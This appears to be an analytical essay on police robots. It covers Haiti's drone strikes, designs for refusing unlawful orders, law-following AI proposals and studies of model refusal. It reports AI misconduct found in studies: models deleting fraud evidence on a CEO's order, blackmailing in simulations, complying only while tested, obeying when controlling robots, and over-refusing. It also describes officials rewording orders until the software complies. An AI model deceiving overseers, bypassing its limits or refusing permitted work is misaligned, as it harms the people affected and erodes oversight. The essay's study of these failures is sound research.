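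The table also shows, in the drones' favour, that bystanders made up a smaller share of the people killed from the air than of those killed on the ground. This comparison depends on investigators correctly identifying who belonged to a gang, which is hard in a neighbourhood that a gang controls. A smaller share of bystanders also doesn't make the other deaths lawful. Human Rights Watch analysed seven videos of attacks and saw nobody who appeared to be committing violence or posing an imminent threat to life. In UNOG's *Haiti UN Human Rights report on impact of the expanding reach*, a spokesperson for the UN's human rights office said that "some, or even most" of the drone and helicopter attacks could be described as targeted killings.

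Harm to bystanders has since declined. BINUH recorded 69 bystanders killed or injured by drones in the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter, ABC Color's *Más de 1.400 personas fueron asesinadas en Haití entre abril y junio* (2026) reports nine, six of them children. Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026) reports that drones killed four people and injured ten in the third quarter, and this count probably also includes only bystanders. Il Post reported on December 2, 2026 that the attacks had slowed because gangs had left some of the central districts that drones hit most often.

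Supporters of using drones against Haiti's gangs can cite AFP's *Haiti gangs under pressure but adapting to crackdown* (2026), which reports that UN experts found that operations including drone attacks had stopped gangs from expanding in the capital. But Diego da Rin, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, said in RTVE's *El terror en Haití también cae del cielo* (2026) that the attacks had not won back territory and had frightened almost three million people who live under gang control. Some gang members later returned to districts that security forces had cleared.

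### How far Haiti carries over

Haiti is a poor guide to how many people an ordinary police force would kill with robots. Its gangs hold territory and fight the state with rifles, and the task force uses explosives in crowded streets. BINUH also knew of no official investigation into the deaths, so operators had little reason to fear punishment. American police face much less pressure to kill, and they are somewhat more likely to have to explain their actions. Human Rights Watch knows of no other country where police have repeatedly used explosive drones of this kind.

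Some of what happened in Haiti could still happen elsewhere. A person steered each drone and watched live video of the target, but this human control did not keep killing rare. Da Rin said people had seen the drones as a last resort against the gangs. Yet Human Rights Watch counted 29 operations from August to October 2025 and 57 from November to January 21, a slightly shorter period. Kristian and the ACLU's Jay Stanley had feared this kind of spread, and it took less than a year.

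The drones have also endangered the people who use them. Reuters' *60 civilians among hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes* (2026) reports that two Haitian officers died when an explosive drone went off by accident at their base in August 2025. Il Post reports that three soldiers from El Salvador, which sent troops to Haiti in October 2026, died while handling one of their own drones. A department that arms robots to protect its officers should also consider the risk of such accidents.

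### A trial that could separate the two effects

The evidence that robots reduce police force comes from unarmed ones, which took away a gun, identified an object as a lighter and, in a simulation, obstructed a killer. The evidence that they increase it comes mainly from armed drones in a country where almost nobody investigates their use. Unarmed robots may therefore make force rarer, while armed ones may make it more common. For a city in a stable country, the case that unarmed robots would reduce force is promising but unproven, and there is almost no direct evidence that armed ones would.

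The evidence lacks a comparison of similar encounters with and without a robot. Several departments could run one with unarmed robots, which the Policing Project's proposed moratorium would allow. They would randomly choose the weeks when each tactical team had a robot for calls about barricaded people. Reviewers from outside the police would then count the uses of force, the injuries, and the number of these calls the teams took on.

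It matters which calls researchers study, because force is rare in most police work. If officers used force on 2% of calls and robots cut this to 1.5%, researchers would need about 10,800 calls with a robot and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If officers used force in 20% of standoffs and robots cut this to 10%, about 200 standoffs with a robot and 200 without would give the same chance.

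Armed robots would need a different test, since no city should arm robots as an experiment. Researchers could put trained officers through the same simulated encounters, in which an actor holds either a real gun or a toy. Half the officers would be in the room with the actor, and half would watch through a robot's camera and control its weapon. The remote officers should shoot fewer people holding toys if fear is the main cause of mistaken shootings, and more if detachment has a larger effect.

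## What a robot should do when an order is unlawful

A police officer who receives an illegal order can refuse it, and in many countries must. A robot can refuse only if its designers have given it a way to. Broadly, they could build it to obey and keep a record, ask the commander to reconsider, refuse, or refuse and also report the order or act against its effects. The rules for human officers are the obvious model, because governments have already had to decide how much disobedience they want in an armed hierarchy.

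### The rules for human officers

Following an order does not excuse the gravest crimes. *Orders and Obedience in the Prison System* (Gonnella, 2026) cites the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, under which judges could treat superior orders only as a reason for a milder sentence, and the UN's 1984 convention against torture, under which such orders cannot justify torture.

The rule for everyday use of force by police is weaker. Under the United Nations Basic Principles of 1990, officers lose the defence of obedience if the force they used killed or seriously injured someone, they knew the order was manifestly unlawful, and they had a reasonable opportunity to refuse. An order is manifestly unlawful if its illegality would be obvious to any reasonable person. The rule doesn't cover an officer who gasses a peaceful crowd and only makes people cough, though national law may still punish the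 act. Superiors are responsible for the unlawful orders they give, and for unlawful force by their officers that they should have known about and didn't do everything in their power to stop. States must not punish officers for refusing an order to use force that would breach the principles, or for reporting colleagues who use such force.

The Council of Europe's *The European Code of Police Ethics* (2001) requires officers to check that their actions are lawful before taking them, and to refuse and report any "clearly illegal" order, without fear of punishment. The word "clearly" is there so that officers don't disobey whenever the law is uncertain. If an officer follows an illegal order in good faith, the superior who gave it may be the only one held responsible. The code doesn't apply to prison staff, but the Council of Europe adopted a separate code in 2012 that gives them a nearly identical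 duty.

Italy has a more graduated rule for its prison police. Officers who think an order is manifestly unlawful must tell the superior why. If the superior repeats the order in writing, the officers must carry it out, and the superior is fully liable. In an emergency the superior can repeat the order orally, but must confirm it in writing by the end of the shift. If carrying out the order would clearly be a crime, officers must refuse and inform their superiors at once.

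Officers also have duties to act. Under a 1979 Council of Europe declaration, police must oppose violations of the law. They must step in immediately if the harm would be serious and imminent, and otherwise report the violation, to someone above their superior if necessary. American courts enforce a duty to intervene. They also enforce a duty to get medical help, which the Basic Principles impose too. In 2022 a federal jury convicted two Minneapolis officers of failing to stop their colleague Derek Chauvin from killing George Floyd, and convicted them and a third officer of failing to give Floyd medical aid.

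These rules don't always work. In April 2020, more than a hundred officers stormed the prison at Santa Maria Capua Vetere, near Naples, on their superiors' orders. Prisoners had protested there two days earlier, but the protest was already over. Video showed officers brutally attacking defenceless men. Most of the accused officers face torture charges, and their trial was still under way when Gonnella, who heads the prisoners' rights association Antigone, wrote about the case. One defence lawyer argued that members of a militarily organised force cannot question orders. Gonnella adds that superiors seldom order a beating explicitly. They tell officers to go in with riot gear and helmets, and everyone knows from past practice what that means.

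### Two orders, four designs

Suppose 400 people with a permit are standing peacefully in a square, holding signs that criticise the mayor. A police commander orders a robot to fire tear gas so that the square will be empty when the mayor arrives. The Basic Principles require police to avoid force, or keep it to a minimum, even when a non-violent assembly is unlawful. This assembly has a permit, so the order clearly violates them.

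In the other case, a robot patrolling a prison at night detects a man choking in his cell. A guard tells it to ignore him and finish its round.

| Design | Tear gas at the protest | The choking prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Obey and record | The robot fires and stores the order with the video | The robot moves on and stores the order with the video |
| Ask the commander to reconsider | The robot states its objection, and fires if the commander repeats the order | The robot states its objection, and moves on if the guard repeats the order |
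| Refuse | The robot doesn't fire | The robot disregards the order and falls back on its standing instructions |
| Refuse and report or act | The robot doesn't fire, and sends the order to an official outside the police | The robot calls medical staff and the control room at once |

The one real advantage of having the robot obey and record is that nobody has to trust a machine's view of the law. A court might later use the recording to convict the commander, if the robot stores it where the police can't delete it. But by then the police have gassed the crowd and ended the protest, and in the prison a man may have died.

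Asking the commander to reconsider works well against honest mistakes, such as confusing this square with another where a permit has expired. Asking also prevents the commander from claiming ignorance later. The Italian rule would strengthen this check by requiring a written, signed confirmation. But a commander who means to break the law will confirm the order anyway. And if the robot objected to one order in three, even honest commanders would learn to confirm without reading.

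A robot that refuses to fire leaves the commander free to send officers with gas launchers. Each of those officers then has to decide whether to obey, and can be punished in court for that decision. The robot's refusal protects the crowd only if some of them refuse too. Having officers available also limits the damage when the robot is wrong. Suppose the commander has seen men with petrol bombs behind a van, out of the robot's view. The refusal delays the police by a minute or two while officers fetch their own equipment. If the department had replaced those officers with robots, a refusal would be far more dangerous when mistaken and far more valuable when correct.

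A report could help while the crowd is still in the square if it reaches someone with the power to call the commander, such as an inspector general or a judge on duty. Going further would be reckless, because a robot that drove between the officers and the crowd could injure people on both sides.

The choking prisoner is a harder case for designers because the order is to do nothing. In the square, a robot can refuse by staying still. Many engineers would naturally make "stop and wait" the safe response to any doubtful order, but in the prison a robot that did this would be obeying the guard. The "refuse" design gets the man help if the robot has standing instructions to call a nurse when someone can't breathe, but not if its only instructions are to patrol and film.

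Asking the guard to reconsider is risky here too, since brain damage can begin after about four minutes without oxygen. The robot should call for help first and argue afterwards. This is mild disobedience, because it only brings people who can examine the man and decide for themselves. If he is pretending, a nurse loses five minutes. Even with 50 false alarms for every real emergency, a nurse would spend about four hours to reach someone who might otherwise have died. Unlocking the cell would be more dangerous, because prisoners would soon learn to fake emergencies to get doors opened, and a guard could walk into an ambush.

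So the two cases suggest different designs. When a robot is ordered to use unlawful force, it seems enough for it to refuse and report the order. For a medical emergency, the robot needs an alarm that the guard on the spot can't cancel.

### The case against AI henchmen

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for building refusal into machines that hold government power. They want such systems to serve their principals, the people they work for, only within the law. They worry about an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever doing so benefits the principal. A henchman would still avoid any offence that might expose its principal, just as a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit.

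Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human officials obey the law partly out of respect for it and partly because they fear prosecution or a lawsuit.
2. A machine has nothing to fear from a court, and it will act as if it respected the law only if its designers make it do so.
3. A machine that is merely loyal will therefore break the law when its principal gains from this and is unlikely to suffer for it.
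4. Legal immunities often protect governments and officials, so the threat of punishing the principal is a weak restraint.
5. The law should therefore bar machines from sensitive government posts unless their developers can show that they rigorously follow the law.

They give the example of a prisoner who must take a medicine every day for a month or his eyesight will be permanently damaged. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. American courts have held since *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976) that deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs violates the Constitution, so he can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system runs the prison and forges the same note, he can't sue the system, because it isn't a "person". The medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune, so he may have no one to sue for the damage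 to his eyesight.

The example doesn't quite prove O'Keefe and colleagues' point. The human warden broke the law as well, and the prisoner went blind in both versions. In the second he also lost compensation, which legislators could restore by making the state liable for whatever its machines do. O'Keefe and colleagues support liability too, but argue that it works poorly where immunity is common. Their stronger reason for having a robot refuse the order is that refusing could save the man's sight, which a lawsuit can't do.

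The paper is mainly about software that works at a computer, but its argument about fear applies equally to a robot with a gas launcher. Its reasoning also covers the choking prisoner, because it counts a failure to act as a violation when the law imposes a duty to act. Legislators would have to give the robot that duty, since today's duties of care bind the staff.

O'Keefe and colleagues care most that machines obey core parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic rules on injuring others. They don't want machines to follow every law strictly, and they accept that a machine might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal. They also consider forbidding governments to use AI agents, but they are sceptical because governments would lose useful services, may need trusted AI to supervise other AI, and may have to keep up with foreign rivals. The last reason has little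 force for police robots, because a city doesn't fall behind a foreign power by keeping tear gas off its machines.

A law-following robot would also follow bad laws. In June 2025 Italy's parliament approved a new crime of prison riot, with one to five years in prison for taking part. Three prisoners acting together are enough, and the offence includes passive resistance that prevents staff from keeping order. Gonnella fears that it could cover three young men who refuse to leave their cell when staff want to put them in solitary confinement without stating a charge. A law-following robot might protect them from an illegal beating, but it would have no ground for refusing to help enforce this law. Human staff have more latitude under the International Corrections and Prisons Association's *Code of Ethical Conduct*, which says they need not follow orders to do anything "illegal or unethical".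 Giving a robot the same latitude would mean trusting its designers' ethics over those of an elected legislature.

### Machines that overrule people

Some military lawyers would let machines refuse much more. Grimal and Pollard argue in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021) that the law of war requires commanders to take every feasible precaution before an attack, so future commanders may have to use AI to question their decisions. They would let the machine reject an order and require commanders to respect its decision.

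Grimal and Pollard compare two national rules. American soldiers may disobey an order only if it is clearly unlawful. German soldiers may also disobey an order that violates human dignity or is of no use to the service. Either rule would probably allow the robot to refuse the tear-gas order, but the difference would matter if the commander sent it to follow a critic of the mayor around a public park all afternoon. That order might not be clearly unlawful, though it would serve no police purpose.

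To apply such rules, they propose "robot rules of engagement", in which several independent systems would each make a single check, so that no one program had to judge the whole order. Some would keep verifying the target and weighing the expected harm, while others would check for human failings such as revenge or self-preservation. The robot should refuse even a lawful order if it found that human error lay behind it.

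Having robots refuse lawful orders because of their tone goes too far for policing. Suppose someone in a crowd throws a brick at an officer, and the commander, audibly furious, orders a robot to block a side street. Blocking the street may be sensible despite the commander's anger. Programming the robot to refuse such orders would give its designers a veto over lawful police decisions.

Grimal and Pollard compare their proposal to an anti-stall system, which lowers an aircraft's nose when a pilot has raised it dangerously high. They acknowledge in a footnote that a faulty system like this led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max in 2019. Two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people, after software acting on a bad reading from a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it.

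A robot that can refuse orders is a clear example of the danger some people see in machines that override their commanders. A mistaken refusal, like any other software error, could recur in every robot running the same program. Criminals could also exploit the rules for refusal, for instance by surrounding themselves with children if they knew this made police robots withdraw. And a department that can't rely on its robots to obey may not be able to stop one that has gone wrong.

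These objections apply more strongly to a robot that overrides its commander than to one that refuses an order. The 737 Max software took control of the aircraft from its pilots, whereas a robot that refuses to fire gas only deprives the commander of the use of that robot. A sensible rule might therefore let robots refuse orders to use force but never orders to stop using it. The rule would need an exception for calling medical help, because a robot that obeyed every order to stop would abandon the choking prisoner if told "Stop trying to help him." This exception would not let the robot resist being switched off.

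### What AI developers have written

O'Keefe and colleagues report that leading AI companies already instruct their systems to follow the law. Some of the companies' published rules also cover abuse of power.

The "constitution" Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude may object and decline, but may not deceive the people it works for, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. For now, Anthropic also tells Claude to essentially rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without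 authorisation, because Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough and mistakes could do serious harm.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, took a similar position in 2025. OpenAI committed to never letting its models facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, but told them not to make themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

Both companies thus want the machine to refuse, but not to report to outside bodies on its own initiative. A police robot could still report if a city required it to, because the city would have authorised the report. Anthropic's rules also contain something like the prison alarm. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict Claude in many ways, but can't stop it from pointing users to emergency services when someone's life is at risk.

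It isn't clear that any of this would govern a police robot. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and allows for specialised ones that don't fully fit it. Many police robots run other companies' software, or very little software at all. Developers may also be unable to check what police do with their products. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, by the research group Forethought, points out that government contracts often forbid the company to keep any data. Such a developer would have to rely on the refusals it had already trained into the system. Forethought wants companies to put rules against helping with coups into their government contracts as well as into documents like the constitution.

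### Whether refusals restrain rulers

The broadest argument for refusal is that it protects whole countries from dictatorship. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going. Robots that fully replaced soldiers could obey one person or a small group, and no soldiers would be left to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues make the same argument and include the police among the people an aspiring dictator would need.

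The best-known evidence is in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupying powers between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. According to Chenoweth, Serbian police ignored orders to shoot at the crowds who drove Slobodan Milošević from power in 2000, and one officer explained that he had known his children would be there.

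The link between defection and success doesn't show how many of the movements won because soldiers defected. Soldiers often abandon a ruler who is already losing, and a very large crowd can cause both the defections and the ruler's fall. Refusals can also fail. In May 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, the army entered the city, and Xu went to prison.

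In ordinary policing, refusal may be rarer still. At Santa Maria Capua Vetere the victims were prisoners, whom few people could see and whom officers had little reason to identify with. Gonnella describes a culture in which officers look after one another and need courage just to apply the law. He reports one exception, in Bari, where the prison's director and a commander brought a case in 2022 over the abuse of a mentally ill prisoner. Human refusal therefore looks like a poor safeguard against everyday brutality, though a better one against a ruler who orders police to fire on a crowd full of their neighbours.

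One person's refusal can prompt others to refuse. In psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 26 of 40 people went on giving what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level. When two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, only 4 of 40 went that far. The robot's refusal in the square might encourage officers to refuse too, but this is unknown, and they might just conclude that it had broken down.

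Robots would also let a ruler find out beforehand whether an order will be obeyed. A president who is considering ordering police to fire on a crowd can't be sure how many would obey, and may hold back for that reason. With robots, officials could test the order 1,000 times in simulation, reword it until the software complied, and then send it to every machine at once. A fleet with reliable safeguards would be a stronger barrier than a police force in which some officers refuse and most don't, but officials who knew of one gap in those safeguards could use it to make the whole fleet comply.

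Closer control by elected leaders can also be defended on democratic grounds. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith and Rozenshtein discuss how AI could let an American president control millions of officials much more closely. Goldsmith asks why this would amount to dictatorship if the AI also obeyed the law, since voters elect the president and not the officials. The same argument could apply to a mayor whose police deliberately delay a reform that voters want. Rozenshtein replies that the argument depends heavily on the AI obeying the law. Nobody is sure how to build such a system, and Congress might lack the power or the will to require it.

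Disobedience can also threaten freedom, as when soldiers turn against their government in a coup. Robots that obeyed only lawful orders would refuse to help either the mutineers or a president who tried to cancel an election. Robots loyal only to the president would resist the coup, but they would also help cancel the election. This is a good reason to prefer robots that follow the law to ones that are merely loyal.

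Robots' refusals shouldn't be the only safeguard against unlawful orders while their reliability is unproven. A city could also keep the older safeguard, human officers who can refuse, by allowing robots at protests only alongside enough officers that the police could not clear a square without them.

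## Whether a machine can recognise an unlawful order, and who may overrule it

A robot can refuse unlawful orders only if it can recognise them. Engineers first tried to make this possible with hand-written rules. Newer robots can use language models, which can interpret far more of what an officer says but don't follow rules as predictably. Robots of both kinds sometimes accept unlawful orders and refuse lawful ones, so a department also has to decide who can overrule a refusal.

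### Checking the order and checking the act

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, listed five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an instruction:

1. Knowledge: does it know how to do this?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to?
3. Priority and timing: can it do this now?
4. Social role: does its relationship to the speaker oblige it to obey?
5. Permissibility: would obeying violate a principle?

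In Briggs and Scheutz's program, the speaker's role works much like rank. A supervisor can give ordinary instructions, but only an administrator can give certain others. The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to and no principle permits it to decline. They write this as obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ), where α is the robot, φ is the goal, and per(α, ¬φ) means the robot may leave the goal undone.

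The demonstration used one principle, that a robot may refuse to do anything that could harm a person or itself. A person told a small humanoid robot standing at an edge to walk forward. It replied that there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, it objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it, and it walked.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech had already built a different kind of check for armed military robots, with a three-year army grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM. Their "ethical governor" tests the act that a robot is about to perform, not the order behind it. It sits between the software that plans an attack and the weapon, and it works in four steps:

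1. It turns sensor data into statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It compares these statements with prohibitions from the laws of war. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks that the mission's rules require the attack. If they merely allow it, the robot doesn't fire.
4. It searches for the weapon and firing position that would do the least unintended harm, and blocks the attack if that harm is still too great for the target's importance.

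In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as cultural property.

Both systems are early work. Arkin's team assumed that robots would eventually identify targets accurately. Scheutz wrote in *Why robots need to be able to say ‘No’* (Robohub, 2016) that his laboratory's programs were "still a long way" from handling everyday cases, such as a child who pretends to play catch and then ducks so that the robot's ball flies out of an open window.

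### An order to search flat 12

Suppose a sergeant tells a robot to open the door of flat 12 and search the rooms. American police generally need a warrant to search a home. The main exceptions are when a resident consents or when police reasonably believe someone inside needs emergency help.

| Check | What the robot finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | It has a program for opening doors with lever handles | Pass |
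| Capacity | Its arm works and the door is unlocked | Pass |
| Timing | It has no more urgent task | Pass |
| Role | The sergeant has logged in as its supervisor, and the department hasn't reserved home searches for a higher rank | Pass |
| Permissibility | The court's database shows no warrant, but the sergeant says the tenant's brother agreed to the search | Unclear |
| Governor | A coded rule forbids entering a home without a recorded legal ground | Blocked until someone settles whether the consent is valid |

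The robot can use its own data to check whether it knows how to carry out the order, whether it is able to, and whether it can do so at that time. It can check the sergeant's role against the staff list. The hardest condition to program is whether the order is permissible, and almost all of the law falls under that condition.

Language models have made this condition easier to check. Someone programming the 2015 system would have had to write a rule about brothers in advance. A language model can produce a question about whether the brother lives in the flat, or flag that a warrant names flat 21. But its output comes from patterns learned in training, so nobody can look up the rule it applied, the way Arkin's team could with the governor. It may also detect a problem with an order and still carry it out. A department could combine the two approaches, using a language model to interpret the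 order and a few coded rules to block particular acts.

### What the robot can't find out

If the brother moved out in March, the search may still be lawful, because the Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990) that police can rely on the consent of someone they reasonably but wrongly believe has authority over a home. The robot would therefore have to judge what the sergeant believed about the brother and whether that belief was reasonable, which it couldn't learn from even a complete list of tenants.

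The sergeant may also have information that the robot lacks, such as what a caller has just told the dispatcher. If the robot accepts everything a commander tells it, its legal check won't protect anyone from a commander who lies, like the robot that accepted a promise to catch it. But it will be useless in most emergencies if it accepts nothing on a commander's word. As a compromise, the robot could check what it can against warrant databases and dispatch records, and log the rest as claims under the officer's name.

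### Orders that a lawyer could defend

Even a robot that had all the facts would receive some orders whose legality is open to argument. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an essay by a former CIA lawyer, explains how much room this gives a government. The US Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's AI for "all lawful purposes". The lawyer argues that this phrase restrains very little, because a use that is only arguably illegal doesn't breach such a contract, and courts have ruled on so few national-security questions that little is definitely illegal. For example, the government would have at least an arguable defence if it used AI to build a profile of every undocumented immigrant in the country from commercial databases and drones.

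Courts have ruled on police searches and arrests far more often, so a larger share of bad police orders should be clearly unlawful. But robots can do things those rulings don't cover. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), the Supreme Court let police look into a greenhouse from a helicopter at 400 feet without a warrant. That ruling doesn't settle whether a police drone may hover 40 feet from a bedroom window.

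A drone that refused only manifestly unlawful orders would fly to the window. If it refused every doubtful order, it would often obstruct lawful police work, and its designers would in effect be settling open legal questions for the whole city. For the military case, the former CIA lawyer suggests relying less on existing law and more on procedure. AI companies would review new uses of their products and could withdraw from bad ones, and people would have to take a meaningful part in decisions about weapons. For the drone, a procedural rule might require approval from a named person outside the investigation before anyone sends it to a window.

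### Programming "reasonable"

Much of police law depends on the word "reasonable", which a programmer can't easily turn into code. Suppose a neighbour hears a scream from a flat, which could be a woman in danger or a television. A programmer might let the robot enter when the chance of an emergency is above 30%, but no court has approved that figure. The programmer would also need a different threshold for each combination of act and danger, because a 10% chance that someone is bleeding to death may justify opening a door but not firing tear gas through it.

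Briggs and Scheutz avoided using numbers by letting their robot decline anything that could *possibly* cause harm. Under that rule, a police robot could decline almost any job, since even opening a door might hurt someone behind it.

A language model can apply "reasonable" without a numerical threshold by comparing the scream with similar cases, much as a judge would. But a slightly different description of the scream might produce a different answer. The department could learn how often this happens only by testing the model on many versions of the same call.

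### Hernandez Delgado's critique

These difficulties bear on the proposal for law-following AI, which would require machines in sensitive government posts to refuse illegal acts. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts the legal side of the proposal. Spain and the United Kingdom already impose duties on some investment funds that aren't legal persons, and could do the same with AI systems. But Hernandez Delgado argues that nobody knows how to build a machine that reliably obeys the law.

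Part of the problem is choosing between the letter of the law and its spirit. If a city banned police robots from filming inside homes, a robot that followed only the wording might film through the windows from the pavement. To see why this is wrong, the robot would have to understand that the ban protects privacy and judge how far that purpose reaches. Hernandez Delgado argues that such judgments bring back the disputes about values that obedience to law was supposed to avoid.

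This objection seems right about hard cases, but a robot doesn't need a theory of privacy to refuse to gas a peaceful crowd that has a permit. Law also has an advantage over a company's list of values, because a court can settle what the law means and the developer can then correct the robot.

Hernandez Delgado's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that a system might show "performative compliance", obeying the law while someone is testing it and stopping when oversight weakens. The paper cites experiments by Anthropic in which models from several companies blackmailed people or leaked secrets in simulated offices. Explicit prohibitions only partly reduced this behaviour. A certificate issued before a robot went on patrol would therefore prove little. Hernandez Delgado recommends repeated tests in varied conditions, monitoring after deployment and a power to restrict the system.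 The tests would also count refusals of lawful requests.

### How often models refuse

Models usually refuse requests that are blatantly illegal. Hernandez Delgado describes a 2025 study in which researchers gave eight models 322 requests to violate the laws of war, for instance by targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90%.

The models did worse with ordinary crime. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, used Chinese and American court judgments to write 5,747 requests for help with 269 kinds of offence. GPT-4o avoided helping in only about 57% of cases. It correctly identified the legal problem in 7% of the Chinese cases and 15% of the American ones, while the best scores were 74% and 55%. A small Llama model avoided helping in 85% of the American cases but identified the problem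 in only 3%. So a model can refuse without identifying the law at stake, which leaves an officer no way to judge whether the refusal is sound. All of these models are now old.

*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested a situation closer to policing, because the illegal order came from a superior. Sixteen models monitored staff messages at a fictional company, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee found evidence of fraud, went to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then messaged that he was trapped and bleeding. The chief executive told each model to delete the employee's messages.

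Each model faced this situation ten times. The models deleted the evidence in 105 of 160 runs, and in 85 of those they had explicitly discussed the fraud or violence first. GPT-4.1 deleted it every time, whereas the newer GPT-5.2 never did and tried to get help for the injured employee in all ten runs. In 39 runs, models refused to delete the messages but did nothing for the employee, which in a prison would mean a robot leaving a choking prisoner without help.

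Models obey the law less often under pressure. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models by having them recommend a supplier under an environmental law that ruled out the cheapest ones. Without added pressure from managers or staff, the models obeyed the law between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. When the request was urgent and the law weakly enforced, none obeyed it more than 9% of the time. Telling the models to follow all laws, whatever the user wanted, restored full compliance in only one of them. There were also many violations when a manager gave the models permission to ignore the rules.

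Policing differs greatly from buying printer toner, and a model might take a law about tear gas more seriously, but police orders are often urgent and usually come from someone in authority. Encouragingly, the model mentioned the law in its stated reasons in 96% of violations, so an auditor who read the log could have noticed the violation. Agents may also ignore rules that nobody points out to them. In *ScrapeBench* (2026), agents with neutral instructions obeyed websites' bans on automated copying less than 5% of the time.

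### From chat to a robot's arm

A model that refuses in conversation may still comply when it controls a machine. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but 18 to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. On a real robot, they refused in 18% of 612 trials with one method of control and in 41% of 252 with another. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot. Models followed the instruction about the can in 174 trials on the real robot and didn't mention pressure, explosion or fire in any of them, although the same models cited these dangers in text.

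*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks in which a harmless-sounding instruction was dangerous because of something in the scene. The models acted unsafely in 14% of cases in chat and 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. The rise came from the three models with downloadable weights. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable increase, and the two from OpenAI acted unsafely in at most 10% of cases in every setting. Sun and colleagues, however, found that closed models also refused much less once they controlled a robot. Differences in the tasks and controls may explain the conflicting results.

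Alt's other findings matter more for police. In 73% of the unsafe cases, the model had identified the danger before acting. Models also gave in to an insistent operator about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. A department that tests a robot only through chat could therefore badly overestimate how often the robot will refuse.

Training can help. In *HazardArena* (2026), researchers added examples of refusal to the training of a real robot arm. The share of dangerous tasks it completed fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, with no loss of performance on safe ones. But the researchers tried only five kinds of task, and they warn that a robot that doesn't finish a dangerous task hasn't necessarily refused it.

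Models also refuse too much. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that they refuse to help people get round rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Alt found that the safest models were sometimes too cautious in harmless scenes.

None of these studies measured how often a model refuses unlawful police orders. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) came closest. It used test questions built from more than 8,000 official documents and found that commercial models struggled with police tasks, especially recommendations that had to rest on facts. A proper test would give a robot several hundred lawful and unlawful orders written by police lawyers and defence lawyers, including some that are urgent and some that the commander repeats.

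### Who can overrule a refusal

Most refusals would probably be mistaken, even with good software. Suppose a department gives its robots 5,000 orders a month, of which five are unlawful. If the robots refuse four of those five and 2% of the lawful orders, they will refuse about 104 orders, about 100 of them wrongly. Officers will want a way to overrule the robots, but anyone who can overrule a mistaken refusal may also be able to overrule a correct one.

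Two situations at flat 12 show the trade-off. In the first, a woman inside is screaming that her husband has a knife. The nearest officer is two minutes away, and she may have thirty seconds. The robot could go in with its lights and loudspeaker on and perhaps interrupt him, but its software misclassifies the screams as sound from a television. In the second, nobody is in danger, but the tenant is a journalist investigating the police, and someone wants to see her notes.

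| Who can overrule the robot | The thirty-second emergency | If that person is the wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|
| The commander alone | The robot goes in within seconds | The search goes ahead, and only the record of the refusal remains |
| A second officer, together with the commander | The robot goes in on time only if the second officer is already following the call | The second officer can't order the search alone, but can collude with the commander or block a rescue |
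| A judge on call | The judge almost certainly answers too late | The judge can approve the search if an officer asks for it, though a higher court can review the decision |
| An outside inspector | The inspector answers too late, unless someone staffs the office day and night | The inspector can approve the search as a favour to the police or the mayor |

Letting only the commander overrule a refusal is best for honest mistakes, which would be the great majority, but it also reduces the refusal to a warning.

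In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) preferred that two people, the operator and ideally the operator's immediate superior, each enter a code to overrule the robot's refusal to attack. The software first explains every rule that the attack would break, and the operator has to tick off each one. It then notifies military lawyers, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. Anyone at the controls can immediately stop the robot from firing, without a second person.

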